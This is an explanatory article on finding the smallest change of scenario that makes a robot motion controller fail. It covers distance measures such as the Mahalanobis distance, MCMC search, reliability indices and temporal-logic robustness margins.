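# Finding the smallest change of scenario that makes a robot motion controller fail

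## What the search looks for, and in which controllers

A robot motion controller is the software that turns a goal and information about the surroundings into movement. Engineers usually test one in a simulator, in a situation they expect it to handle. They then want to know how far that situation can change before the robot collides, stalls or misses its target. One way to find out is to search for the smallest change that causes a failure. This search is part of safety validation, which checks whether an autonomous system behaves safely in its intended environment. Most of the tools for the search come from statistics and optimisation.

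To study robot controllers by sampling, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, built a square arena that a point-sized robot has to cross from the lower left to the upper right. The arena is 2.4 units wide, and fifteen points scattered around the middle determine the obstacles. Each point produces a small round blob, and blobs that are close enough together fuse. If one unit is a metre, the arena's formula leaves a gap between the blobs of two points 38 centimetres apart with no others nearby. Moving one point 3 centimetres towards the other closes the gap. A robot that used to pass through now meets a wall with a notch in it, and a controller that steers only by its current sensor readings may push into the notch until time runs out. One of the controllers that Zhou and colleagues trained has this weakness and gets stuck in about 10% of runs.

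The *scenario* is everything the tester can set before a run. In the arena, it is thirty numbers, two coordinates for each of the fifteen points. A *rollout* is one run of the controller in one scenario. The *nominal scenario* is the reference layout, where the tester expects the controller to succeed. The *deviation* is the difference between that layout and the one under test. Here, one point is 3 centimetres out of place. To compare deviations, the tester has to choose a distance. The *nearest failure* is the failing scenario with the smallest deviation under that distance.

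Scenarios can vary in more than their obstacles. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robot arms that pick up and place objects, uses eight parameters. They include the friction coefficient (0.05 to 1.2), the object's mass (50 grams to 2 kilograms), its size (2 to 12 centimetres), its shape (box, cylinder, sphere or irregular) and the number of obstacles (up to five). Each rollout ends in success or in one of four failures: a missed grasp, a lost grip, a collision or a timeout. It is not obvious how to compare a small change in friction with a change from a box to a cylinder, so the choice of distance needs its own discussion.

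### Four kinds of controller

A *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT) is a planner that works out a complete path before the robot moves. It is a form of sampling-based motion planning, which Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023), in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, count among the fundamental ways to generate robot motion. In the version that Zhou and colleagues test, the planner first checks whether a straight line from start to goal is clear. If not, it draws a random configuration (a position for the point robot, a set of joint angles for an arm), finds the nearest node already in the tree, and adds the new configuration if the straight line between them is clear. After each addition, it checks for a clear line to the goal. Once it finds one, the robot follows that branch to the goal.

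All of the planner's randomness comes from that sequence of random configurations. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2010) explains that if a path exists, the probability that a sampling-based planner misses it approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018) prove this for RRT in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, provided that some path keeps a certain clearance from the obstacles. But *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses that such guarantees do not apply to a finite number of samples. An RRT planner with a time limit can therefore fail in a scenario that it solves on the next attempt. An unlucky sequence can make it fail even in the nominal scenario, where the deviation is zero.

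The tester can fix the random seed, count failures over many seeds, or, as Zhou and colleagues do, let the search vary the random configurations together with the scenario. Fixing the seed works better in a simulator than on a real machine. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) use a randomised path planner as their example of software that is hard to test. They write that controlling the random number generator may reproduce a behaviour in a unit test, but that reproducing it in a complete real system can be practically impossible.

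An *imitation-learned policy* is a neural network that copies demonstrations. In the arena, the network takes eighteen numbers as input, the robot's position and sixteen distance readings from a laser scanner, and outputs a heading. The demonstrations are smoothed RRT paths. Half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, so a network that predicted a single averaged heading would steer straight into it. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the network choose among 100 directions. The policy has no randomness at run time, so the same scenario always gives the same motion. Many newer imitation policies instead generate a probability distribution over short sequences of actions and draw from it; *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) deals with policies of this sort. Engineers worry about how much imitation depends on the training data. According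 to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), even a minor shift in the environment that seems insignificant to a person may take a policy outside the range its data support.

A *reinforcement-learned policy* is also a neural network, but it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Zhou and colleagues train one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, to move a seven-joint arm to targets under a table divider. During training, the network outputs a mean action and a spread, and the robot explores by taking a random action from that range. During evaluation, the robot always takes the mean action, which removes this source of randomness. For both kinds of learned policy, however, training starts from random weights and processes data in random order, so two training runs can produce networks with different weak spots. The nearest failure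 found for one trained network may therefore not carry over to the next version.

A *dynamical-system controller* uses no randomness and, in its basic form, no learning. At every position, it takes an arrow pointing straight at the target and multiplies it by a matrix that bends it around obstacles. Zhou and colleagues use a version by Huber, Billard and Slotine. Far from any obstacle, the matrix leaves the arrow almost unchanged. Closer in, it shrinks the part of the motion that heads into the obstacle and stretches the part that runs along the surface. At the surface, the inward part is zero and the sideways part is twice its original size, so the robot slides past. The method guarantees mathematically that a point robot reaches its target without getting stuck, under assumptions about obstacle shape. It also needs the position and geometry of every obstacle. *Neural Contractive Dynamical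 Systems* (2024) states this requirement for a learned relative of the method. Failures tend to occur where the guarantee's assumptions don't hold, for instance when the robot is a bulky arm and the guarantee covers only its hand.

### Four questions about failure

People who test controllers ask at least four different questions, which the literature does not always distinguish. Suppose that one obstacle can shift left or right along a line, and that the controller fails if the shift reaches 4 centimetres to the left or 6 centimetres to the right. The people who set up the obstacle tend to place it too far right, and their errors follow a bell curve centred 3 centimetres to the right, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. That curve is the *prior*, the probability distribution over scenarios that the tester assumes before looking at the controller.

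*Falsification* is the search for any example of failure. A failing shift of 20 centimetres to the right is enough, and so is any other failing shift.

The nearest failure and the most likely failure can differ. Here the nearest is 4 centimetres to the left, but the most likely is 6 centimetres to the right because the prior is far higher there. The two coincide if the prior peaks at the nominal scenario and falls off evenly with the chosen distance, and many authors choose such a prior. In the navigation arena, Zhou and colleagues draw obstacle positions uniformly, so all failing layouts are equally likely, but the nearest one is still well defined once someone picks a nominal layout.

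*What do failures look like as a whole?* In the example, nearly all failures lie on the right, with fewer than one in 250 on the left.

*How probable is failure?* About 6.7%.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines three tasks: falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation. In black-box validation, the tester runs the system and observes the result without reasoning about its internals. According to the survey, falsification helps to discover unknown failure modes and find regions where the system operates safely, while a failure probability matters for acceptance and certification. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) also treats falsification and failure probability separately, then covers formal methods, which derive guarantees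 from a mathematical model.

Some researchers argue for studying failures as a whole. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, point out that falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, usually the most extreme or the most likely one. An engineer who repairs that failure may leave unrelated ones in place. Sampling from the whole distribution of failures shows how many kinds there are and which deserve attention first.

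The nearest failure gives a tolerance, which is how far a scenario can change before the controller fails. If a controller fails when a shelf moves 4 centimetres, whoever installs the shelf needs to know, however unlikely that move is. Finding the tolerance requires no prior over scenarios, which helps when nobody has data on how shelves move. But the nearest failure may never occur in practice. And while one example is enough to show that a controller can fail, a tolerance requires an argument that no smaller change makes it fail, including changes the tester did not try.

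Average success rates don't show how small a change can cause a failure either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the success rate of SmolVLA, a policy that acts on camera images and instructions in everyday language, drops from 0.79 to 0.64 when the objects' layout changes. This is good evidence of fragility, but the same drop could occur if every failure needed a large rearrangement.

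### A change of scenario is not a change of motion

A scenario is an input to a rollout, and the robot's trajectory is an output. Either can change a lot while the other barely changes. If an obstacle sits in the middle of the route, shifting it by one centimetre may send the robot round the left side instead of the right, which is a very different motion but not a failure. A robot may also follow almost its usual path and fail by clipping a corner that has moved a few centimetres.

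Zhou and colleagues sample scenarios with "minimal straight-line deviation", where deviation is the average distance between the robot's trajectory and the straight line from its start to its end. This is an output quantity, but it is easy to confuse with the size of a change of scenario. Sampling for low values finds obstacle layouts that let the robot go nearly straight. For the RRT planner, these are easy layouts with an open corridor along the diagonal. The search has no nominal scenario and does not look for failure. It is meant to show representative behaviour, which it does well, but the layouts don't show how small a change would make the planner fail. From here on, deviation without further qualification means the change of scenario.

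The aim is similar to that of adversarial examples in machine learning, which are images that a classifier gets wrong after someone has altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers usually find these with *gradients*, which give the direction of change in every pixel that increases the classifier's error, so they can adjust all the pixels at once. This method does not transfer easily to robot controllers, because a rollout passes through hundreds of simulator steps with contacts and collisions. Zhou and colleagues rule out adversarial perturbation algorithms for their problem because simulator steps are typically not differentiable. Some simulators are differentiable, however. Delecki and colleagues differentiate through whole simulations of a pendulum, a car and a lunar lander, and *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) reports that sampling with gradients converges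 more than twice as fast as sampling without them where a differentiable simulator is possible.

The other difference is that many scenario vectors describe physically impossible situations, such as a box inside a table or a negative friction coefficient, whereas any array of pixel values is an image. Other scenarios are possible but useless as tests, such as a wall across the arena that would defeat any controller. The search therefore needs limits. Zhou and colleagues confine obstacle points to a central square. Corso and colleagues describe a softer limit, a penalty on disturbances that break the rules of the domain. In driving tests, this keeps the other road users within traffic law.

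### Sampling by independent draws and by a random walk

Without gradients, the search has to run the controller in many scenarios and choose them well. The simplest method is *Monte Carlo* sampling, which draws scenarios at random from the prior, runs each one, and counts the failures. In an example from artint.info's *Stochastic Simulation*, an event with probability 0.14 occurs in about 140 of 1,000 samples. The method is easy to run in parallel and directly gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, but it works badly when failures are rare. If one scenario in 10,000 fails, a batch of 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. In a pendulum example in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), every trajectory from plain Monte Carlo was safe, while a sampler that had learned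 where failures were likely found more than one kind.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) replaces the independent draws with a random walk. The tester first defines a score that is high for scenarios of interest, which in a nearest-failure search are those that fail or almost fail and lie close to the nominal scenario. At each step, the algorithm makes a small random change to the current scenario, runs the controller in the changed scenario and compares the two scores. If the new score is higher, the walk moves to the new scenario. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability that depends on how much lower. In the simplest version, a scenario with half the score is accepted half the time. After a rejection, the walk stays at the current scenario, which is counted again.

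Unlike plain hill-climbing, the walk occasionally steps downhill. This lets it leave one group of failures and reach another, though a wide stretch of safe scenarios between them can delay it for a very long time. Under the accept-or-reject rule, the walk in the long run visits each region of scenarios in proportion to the region's total score, so the visited scenarios are a sample from the distribution that the score defines.

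MCMC is thus most naturally suited to describing failures as a whole. It becomes a search for the nearest failure only when the score favours small deviations strongly enough. Even then, the distance to the closest failing scenario on the list is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure.

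## Measuring how far a scenario departs from the nominal one

Before searching for the nearest failure, the tester has to decide which quantities may change, what units to express them in, and how to combine the changes into one number. These decisions can determine which failure the search returns.

### Which quantities may change

A nearest-failure search changes the controller's surroundings but keeps the controller fixed, because varying its settings too would mostly confirm that bad tuning causes failures. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots*, vary both for a four-wheeled robot driving up a ramp. The slope ranges from 0 to 30 degrees, synthetic ice is either present or absent, and three adjustable gains set how the wheel controller reacts to errors. They search in the opposite direction, from a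 failed run to the nearest combination that they predict would succeed. Changing only the gains gives a repair that the robot can make by itself, while changing only the ramp conditions gives what they call a counterfactual, which a person would have to carry out.

The distance between scenarios should ignore the configurations that the RRT planner samples at random, because the person arranging the obstacles cannot control them. An unlucky sequence of samples can then make the planner fail at distance zero, in the nominal scenario itself, so the tester also has to decide how often a planner must fail before a scenario counts as failing.

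### Units and norms

Smith and Ramamoorthy use the *Euclidean distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They code ice as 0 or 1 and give the slope in degrees. Taken literally, this makes covering the ramp with ice count as much as tilting it by one degree. If the slope were in radians, adding ice would count almost twice as much as tilting the ramp from flat to 30 degrees, which is a change of 0.52.

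Corso and colleagues describe the same trouble in a score for how close a run came to failing, where an engine speed in revolutions per minute outweighs an angle in radians. They write that dividing each quantity by its range would help, but that the range may not be known. For scenarios, the tester usually knows the range because the tester chose it, but the measured departure then depends on that choice. In ROBOGATE, where objects weigh up to 2 kilograms, a change of 100 grams is about 5% of the range. If the testers had included objects of up to 4 kilograms, the same change would count for half as much, even though the robot and the object would be the same.

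Even where every quantity has the same unit, there are several ways to combine the changes. The *maximum distance* is the largest single change. The *count of changes* is the number of quantities that differ at all. Here are three changes to the fifteen obstacle points of the navigation arena:

| Change of layout | Euclidean | Maximum | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves 3 cm to the right | 3 cm | 3 cm | 1 |
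| One point moves 11.6 cm to the right | 11.6 cm | 11.6 cm | 1 |
| All fifteen points move 3 cm to the right | 11.6 cm | 3 cm | 15 |

One large displacement and fifteen small ones can be the same size under the Euclidean distance. The maximum distance suits installation tolerances, such as a requirement to place every obstacle within 3 centimetres of its mark. A search under that distance can move every obstacle by the full tolerance at once, which is a severe test. Counting the displaced objects suits mistakes, such as a worker putting one object in the wrong place. The count ignores how far each object moved, so it needs a separate limit on the size of each change.

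The measured change also depends on how the scene is described. If a shelf holding five cups slides 2 centimetres, the change is 2 centimetres when the tester records the shelf's position, but about 4.5 centimetres when the tester records the positions of the five cups and uses the Euclidean distance. A good distance should account for the fact that the cups cannot easily move independently.

### Scaling by expected variation

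A more principled unit is the amount by which each quantity normally varies. Suppose that when people place an obstacle and a target, the obstacle's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the target's height has one of 0.035 metres. Moving the obstacle 0.2 metres or raising the target 0.07 metres is then a change of two standard deviations, so each change has a distance of 2. If both changes happen together and the two quantities vary independently, the distance is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

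The *Mahalanobis distance* extends this to quantities that vary together. With x for the tested scenario and x₀ for the nominal one, it is

d² = (x − x₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x₀).

Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal contains the squared spreads, and the other entries record how strongly each pair of quantities varies together. Without correlations, the formula reduces to dividing each change by its spread and taking the Euclidean distance. For two quantities with spread 1, correlation ρ and changes a and b, it becomes

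d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

Now suppose two obstacles stand on the same cart, so that their positions have a correlation of 0.9. If both shift by 1 in the same direction, d² = 0.2/0.19 and d = 1.03. If they shift by 1 in opposite directions, d² = 3.8/0.19 and d = 4.47. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases. A badly parked cart would move both obstacles together, but hardly anything would move them in opposite directions, so the opposite shifts count as a much larger departure.

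The drawback is that the tester has to supply Σ. An estimate from recorded layouts is invertible only if there are more layouts than quantities, so the arena's thirty coordinates require at least 31 recordings, and many more for a stable estimate. Without such data, the tester has to guess the spreads or use physical units instead.

### When the nearest failure is also the most likely one

For one common choice of prior, a short derivation shows that the two failures coincide. Let the prior be Gaussian, centred on the nominal scenario, with covariance Σ. Its density is a constant times exp(−d²/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance. Taking the negative logarithm gives

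−log density = d²/2 + constant.

The constant is the same for every scenario, so the failing scenario with the smallest d has the highest density. The nearest failure is therefore also the most likely one.

Structural engineers have used this kind of distance for half a century. They describe a beam or a bridge by uncertain quantities such as load and strength, then transform these into independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In this *standard normal space*, a surface separates safe combinations from failing ones. The *design point* is the point on the surface closest to the origin, and its distance from there is the *Hasofer–Lind reliability index*, β. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, add that under the usual regularity assumptions the design point also has the highest probability density on the surface. *Decision-theoretic reliability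 sensitivity* (2021) attributes this to rotational symmetry, since the standard normal density falls off equally in every direction. For a robot tested under a Gaussian prior centred on the nominal scenario, β is the Mahalanobis distance from the nominal scenario to the nearest failure.

Engineers adopted the index because its predecessor, Cornell's index, depended on how they wrote the failure condition. Cornell's index divides the mean of a safety margin by the margin's spread. *Reliability Index of Simply Supported Beam Based on HL Method* writes the margin for strength C and load S as both C − S and ln(C/S). Both margins are zero when load equals strength, but they give different indices. Suppose a robot has 1.0 metre of free space in front of it (spread 0.2) and needs 0.5 metres to stop (spread 0.1). The difference gives an index of 2.24, and the logarithm of the ratio gives about 2.45.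 The index that Hasofer and Lind (1974) proposed in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* depends only on where failure begins, so rewriting the condition cannot change it.

Rewriting the condition can still mislead the search. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives an example in which a sampling method converges on a failure at distance 5, while the true failure probability corresponds to distance 4. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about 110. Another version of the condition causes no trouble, although it has the same boundary between safe and failing cases, because its margin has a different shape away from the boundary.

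The failure probability depends on the shape of the failure boundary as well as the distance to the nearest failure. If the boundary is flat, the probability is Φ(−β), where β is the distance and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so a nearest failure at distance 2 means 2.3%. If a controller with two uncertain quantities failed everywhere beyond distance 2, the probability would be 13.5%. There can also be a second failure at almost the same distance on the other side of the origin. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) gives an example of a curved boundary with design points at (−2.741, 0.965) and (2.916, 1.036), which are 2.91 and 3.09 from the origin. Treating the boundary as flat at each point gives a total failure probability of 0.28%. The farther point contributes about a third of this, which a search that stopped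 at the nearest failure would miss.

The distance also does not indicate how severe a failure is. Broccardo and Royset point out that two systems with the same design-point distance can fail very differently, with one barely crossing the failure boundary and the other going far beyond it. Typical failures lie farther from the nominal scenario than the design point does, which matters when interpreting the failures a sampler returns.

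### Where the equivalence breaks

The derivation needs a prior centred on the nominal scenario. In the earlier example of the shifting obstacle, the prior was centred to the right of nominal. The failure nearest to nominal, on the left, was 3.5 spreads from that centre, while the most likely failure was only 1.5 spreads from it.

It also needs a density that falls with distance, which rules out the uniform prior of the navigation arena. A tester could map a uniform prior to standard normal space by matching percentiles, but equal movements of an obstacle would then count as unequal changes. For an obstacle placed uniformly along a 1-metre stretch, moving from 50 to 60 centimetres would be a change of 0.25, while moving from 89 to 99 centimetres would be a change of 1.10. The tester would be better off choosing a distance directly.

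The most likely failure can also depend on which variable the tester uses to describe the scenario. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) explains why this happens for neural-network parameters. When one variable replaces another, the probability density has to be divided by the rate at which the new variable changes with the old one. This rate can vary from one region to another, so the point of highest density can move.

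Suppose a wheeled robot brakes on a floor whose friction coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The robot slides into a shelf if the coefficient is 0.3 or less and tips over if it is 0.72 or more. The density at 0.3 is about 1.5 times the density at 0.72, so sliding is the most likely failure. A second tester agrees about the robot, the floor and every probability, but describes the floor by stopping distance, which is proportional to 1 divided by the friction coefficient. This conversion multiplies each density by the square of the friction coefficient, up to a constant. The density at the tipping boundary is then 3.8 times the density at the sliding boundary, so tipping is the most likely failure.

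The nearest failure stays the same as long as the distance is always measured in the same physical quantity. Both testers can measure the change in friction and agree that 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than 0.72 is. They also agree if they measure distance in standard normal space, because percentiles are the same whether one records friction or stopping distance. The two failures then lie at distances of 2.0 and 2.2. With several dependent quantities, however, the result can depend on the order in which the transformation handles them. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) proposes another remedy, which is to redefine the density so that its peak stays at the same point under any change of variables.

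Distances in standard normal space can be hard to interpret in practice. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) warns that equal shifts there can correspond to quite different shifts in physical units. For example, if an object's mass has a median of 500 grams and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7, moving one unit up from the median gives a mass of about 1 kilogram, and moving one unit down gives about 250 grams. Users therefore need to see the masses as well as the distance.

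### Obstacles without names, extra objects and new shapes

The software numbers the fifteen points in the navigation arena, but the numbering doesn't affect the blobs the robot encounters. If points 4 and 9 are half a metre apart and swap places, the arena is identical, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists of coordinates is 71 centimetres. The tester therefore matches the new points to the nominal ones before measuring, using the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. There are about 1.3 trillion pairings of fifteen points, but standard assignment algorithms find the best one without trying them all. Matching is unnecessary for small changes, because the original numbering is already the best match if no point moves more than half the smallest gap between nominal points. Matching would be wrong if the objects differed in ways that affect the task, such as a heavy box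 and a light one.

Adding or removing an object has no natural size in centimetres. One option is to assign it one, for example by treating each addition or removal as equal to moving an object 30 centimetres. If the sizes of changes are added together, moving an object more than 60 centimetres then counts as a larger change than removing it and putting in a new one. This may be sensible, but the tester has to intend it. A cleaner option is to run separate searches and report one nearest failure with the original objects, another with one object added, and so on.

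A prior does not fix the comparison between layouts with different numbers of obstacles, because the result can depend on the unit of length. A layout's probability density includes a factor of "per square metre" for each obstacle, so switching from metres to centimetres divides the density by 10,000 per obstacle. A layout with one extra obstacle is divided by 10,000 one more time, which could change which failure counts as most likely.

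We can measure a change between categories, such as box to cylinder, using their prior probabilities. If 70% of objects are boxes and 10% are cylinders, the switch lowers the logarithm of the probability by ln 7, or 1.95. Setting this equal to d²/2 gives d = 1.97, so the switch counts about as much as moving the obstacle by two standard deviations.

When a shape changes gradually, the tester can record a few dimensions, such as width and height, or compare whole surfaces. The measured size of the change can depend heavily on the measure chosen. If a mug gains a spike 5 centimetres long and as thick as a pencil, the greatest distance between the old surface and the new one (the *Hausdorff distance*) is 5 centimetres, but the mug's volume grows by only about 2 cubic centimetres. A gripper that closes on the spike will fail, so for grasping, the distance between surfaces is a safer measure than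 volume. Some tests of grasping policies deform the object's mesh directly, and they need a limit on this kind of distance to keep the object recognisable.

### Disturbances over time, and images

A scenario can include pushes or gusts during the run if the tester fixes the whole sequence beforehand. Corso and colleagues treat such sequences as the general case, with fixed parameters and starting conditions as special cases. If the pushes at different time steps are independent and have the same spread, d² is the sum of the squared pushes, each measured in units of that spread. A single push of 2 spreads and a steady push of 0.2 spreads over 100 steps therefore both have d = 2. Their maximum distance is 2 for the single push and 0.2 for the steady one.

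If the simulator runs at twice the rate, the steady push covers 200 steps and its distance rises to 2.83, unless the tester rescales the spread to match. Real disturbances also rarely change direction at every step, which the tester can model by correlating neighbouring steps. With a correlation of 0.9, two equal pushes in the same direction have d = 1.03 and two in opposite directions have d = 4.47, as for the obstacles on the cart. The Mahalanobis distance is then smaller for smooth gusts than for jitter that could occur only in a simulator.

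For policies that act on camera images, pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a scenario has changed. A slight shift of the camera strongly changes the pixels along every edge in the picture, although a person would hardly notice. An adversarial pattern may change every pixel by an invisible amount, but a camera is unlikely to record such a pattern, so a small change also has to be realistic. Smith and Ramamoorthy encode their robot's camera images with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. They then select by hand the two numbers that best represent the ramp's material and steepness. Moving between two points in such a compressed space tends to give a smooth series of plausible images, but the numbers have no physical unit, and equal steps need not correspond to equal changes of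 slope. Where a simulator renders the images, it is simpler to change the slope or the lighting in the scene and measure that change directly.

### Counting edits to a planning problem

For planners that work with facts that are either true or false, such as "the truck is at the depot", the size of a change is the number of edits. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, look for the fewest edits that make a planning problem admit plans with a required property. The edits can change the initial state, the goal, or the preconditions that determine when an action is allowed.

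In an example from Gigante and colleagues, a driver has to deliver meat and coffee by truck. The truck is at the depot, the driver is at the coffee shop, and there is no way to walk between them, so no plan exists. If the driver starts at the depot, the deliveries become possible. Gigante and colleagues define an edit to the initial state as changing one fact, so moving the driver takes two edits, one to remove the driver from the coffee shop and one to add the driver at the depot. A single edit that left the driver in both places would also solve the problem. They exclude such answers with plausibility constraints, which serve the same purpose as the limits that keep obstacles out of tables in a simulator.

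The number of edits in a change depends heavily on what counts as an edit. Gigante and colleagues define an edit to a goal as adding or removing one combination of true and false facts that satisfies it. If a goal fixes two of 20 facts, 262,144 combinations satisfy it. Also requiring the truck to be at the depot adds only one condition, but it removes half of these combinations, which counts as 131,072 edits.

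Gigante and colleagues distinguish changes after which at least one plan has the required property from changes after which all plans have it. The distinction is useful for testing because a planner that chooses among several valid plans may behave well by luck. If the property is undesirable, the smallest change that permits it shows when the planner might go wrong, and the smallest change that enforces it shows when the planner must go wrong. Both definitions require the changed problem to have a solution, so they cannot identify the smallest change that leaves the planner with no plan, which is the failure a tester may care about most. In the truck example, the change instead turns a problem with no plan into one that has a plan.

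A major advantage of discrete edits is that a program can rule out every smaller change. Gigante and colleagues prove their result for initial states with a procedure that tries every state within a given number of edits. With 50 facts and at most three edits, there are 20,876 states to check. Obstacle positions that vary continuously can't be listed this way. Each check can take a lot of computation, but in five of the six cases they analyse, the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as finding a plan. For the remaining case, in which all plans must comply and the preconditions may change, they prove only a higher upper bound on the complexity.

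*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) keeps the problem fixed and looks for the closest alternative sequence of actions that reverses the outcome. This changes the robot's behaviour, so it is not a deviation in the sense used here, but it shows how easily a reasonable distance goes wrong. One of Belle's measures is the difference in length between the two plans. In his example, the robot's original plan is to pick up a glass object, drop it and repair it. Belle gives picking it up and dropping it, which is one action shorter, as the nearest plan that leaves the object broken. But picking it up, dropping it and picking it up again also leaves it broken and has the same length as the original, so the measure, taken literally, puts that plan at distance zero.

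Belle identifies a flaw in another measure, which compares how many kinds of fact the two plans involve. In his example, a robot picks up and drops an object that is not fragile, and in the closest plan that breaks the object, the robot cools it rapidly before dropping it. Adding a pointless pick-up and drop of another object barely changes the measure. Belle therefore minimises both measures jointly, which removes the pointless actions.

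### How the distance can reverse a ranking

Return to the obstacle with a spread of 0.1 metres and the target with a spread of 0.035 metres, and let the two vary independently. Controller A fails whenever the obstacle moves at least 0.12 metres towards the robot, wherever the target is. Controller B fails only when the obstacle moves at least 0.08 metres towards the robot and the target also rises by at least 0.07 metres. Their nearest failures are at these distances:

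| Distance | Controller A | Controller B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, in metres | 0.12 | 0.106 | A |
| Maximum, in metres | 0.12 | 0.08 | A |
| Count of changes | 1 | 2 | B |
| Mahalanobis | 1.2 | 2.15 | B |

The controllers are the same in every row. B's failure looks close to the nominal scenario in metres because a rise of 0.07 metres is a short distance. But a rise that large is rare relative to the expected variation, and the failure also requires the obstacle to shift at the same time.

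If the spreads are right and the variation is Gaussian, A fails in 11.5% of set-ups and B in 0.5%, so a buyer who ranked the controllers by distance in metres would choose the one that fails more than twenty times as often. At a site where the target's height varies by 0.2 metres, B would fail in about 7.7% of set-ups and lose most of its advantage. The second site could not work this out from a published distance alone. If the tester publishes the failing scenarios in physical units and the assumed spreads, each site can recompute the distance for its own conditions.

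## Deciding when a controller counts as failing

The comparison of controllers A and B assumed a sharp rule for when each one fails, but in practice the tester has to write that rule. The obvious rule counts a rollout as a failure if the robot collides, runs out of time or misses its target. This yes-or-no outcome is enough for counting failures, but it gives a search almost no information about how close a successful rollout came to failing.

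Suppose a controller fails once an obstacle has moved 6 centimetres towards the robot's route. Shifts of 1, 3 and 5 centimetres all count equally as successes, so the results don't show that 3 centimetres is closer to failure than 1. The search must therefore try changes at random until it finds a failure. This takes a few tries with one obstacle, but could take far too many with the arena's thirty coordinates. Zhou and colleagues point out that a random walk can get stuck when the target behaviour occurs only in a very small part of the space. They replace the all-or-nothing condition with a bell curve, so that rollouts score higher the closer they come to meeting it.

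Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, describe the same difficulty for a car that has to stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds. If the car peaks at 60 km/h in one run and 115 km/h in another, both runs pass. Subtracting each top speed from 120 gives 60 and 5, so a search can build on the second run, which came closer to failing. A number of this kind is a *failure margin*, which is positive for a success and zero or negative for a failure.

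### Margins for collisions, targets and deadlines

For collisions, the natural margin is the *clearance*, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle during the rollout. For a missed target, it is the permitted error minus the robot's final distance from the target. If the robot may stop up to 5 centimetres away and stops 2 centimetres away, the margin is 3 centimetres. For a deadline, the margin is the time left when the robot arrives.

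Each of these margins suits some failures better than others. In the navigation arena, a robot that touches an obstacle slides along it, so contact is not a failure and clearance is the wrong margin. The learned policy fails there by getting stuck. The final distance separates stuck robots from the rest, but if a rollout ends as soon as the robot comes within 5 centimetres of the target, every success has a margin close to zero. The final distance then gives the search no more guidance than yes-or-no outcomes until it finds its first stuck robot. Time left works better, because layouts that force a longer detour leave less of it. It is undefined for robots that never arrive, so the tester can use minus the remaining distance for those.

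### Combining requirements with temporal logic

Most tasks have several requirements at once, such as reaching the goal and never touching an obstacle. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. *STL-GCS* (2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that has to stay safe throughout and reach its goal within 10 seconds. With c(t) for the distance to the nearest obstacle and g(t) for the distance to the goal, both in centimetres, and a goal region with a radius of 10 centimetres, the formula is

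G[0,T] (c(t) > 0) ∧ F[0,10] (10 − g(t) > 0).

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". T is the length of the rollout.

The formula turns into a failure margin, called its *robustness*, in a few mechanical steps. Each comparison becomes the amount by which it holds. "Always" becomes the minimum over time, because one bad moment is enough to break the requirement. "Eventually" becomes the maximum over time, because one good moment is enough to meet it. "And" becomes the smaller of the two results:

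robustness = min( smallest c(t), 10 − smallest g(t) in the first 10 seconds ).

Here are four rollouts, with all values in centimetres:

| Rollout | Smallest clearance | Closest approach to goal | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal scenario | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Obstacle nearer the route | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Robot clips the obstacle | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Robot gets stuck on the way | 12 | 35 | −25 |

The clearance of −1 means that the robot overlapped the obstacle by a centimetre, which some simulators allow.

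Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define robustness in this way for a close relative of STL and use it to guide a random walk (a *hit-and-run* search) towards failures. They state two properties that make it a good margin. First, a positive value means that the rollout meets the requirement, a negative value means that it does not, and zero is inconclusive. Second, when the value is positive, any other trajectory that stays within that distance of the robot's trajectory at every moment also meets the requirement. In the nominal rollout above, that distance is 7 centimetres.

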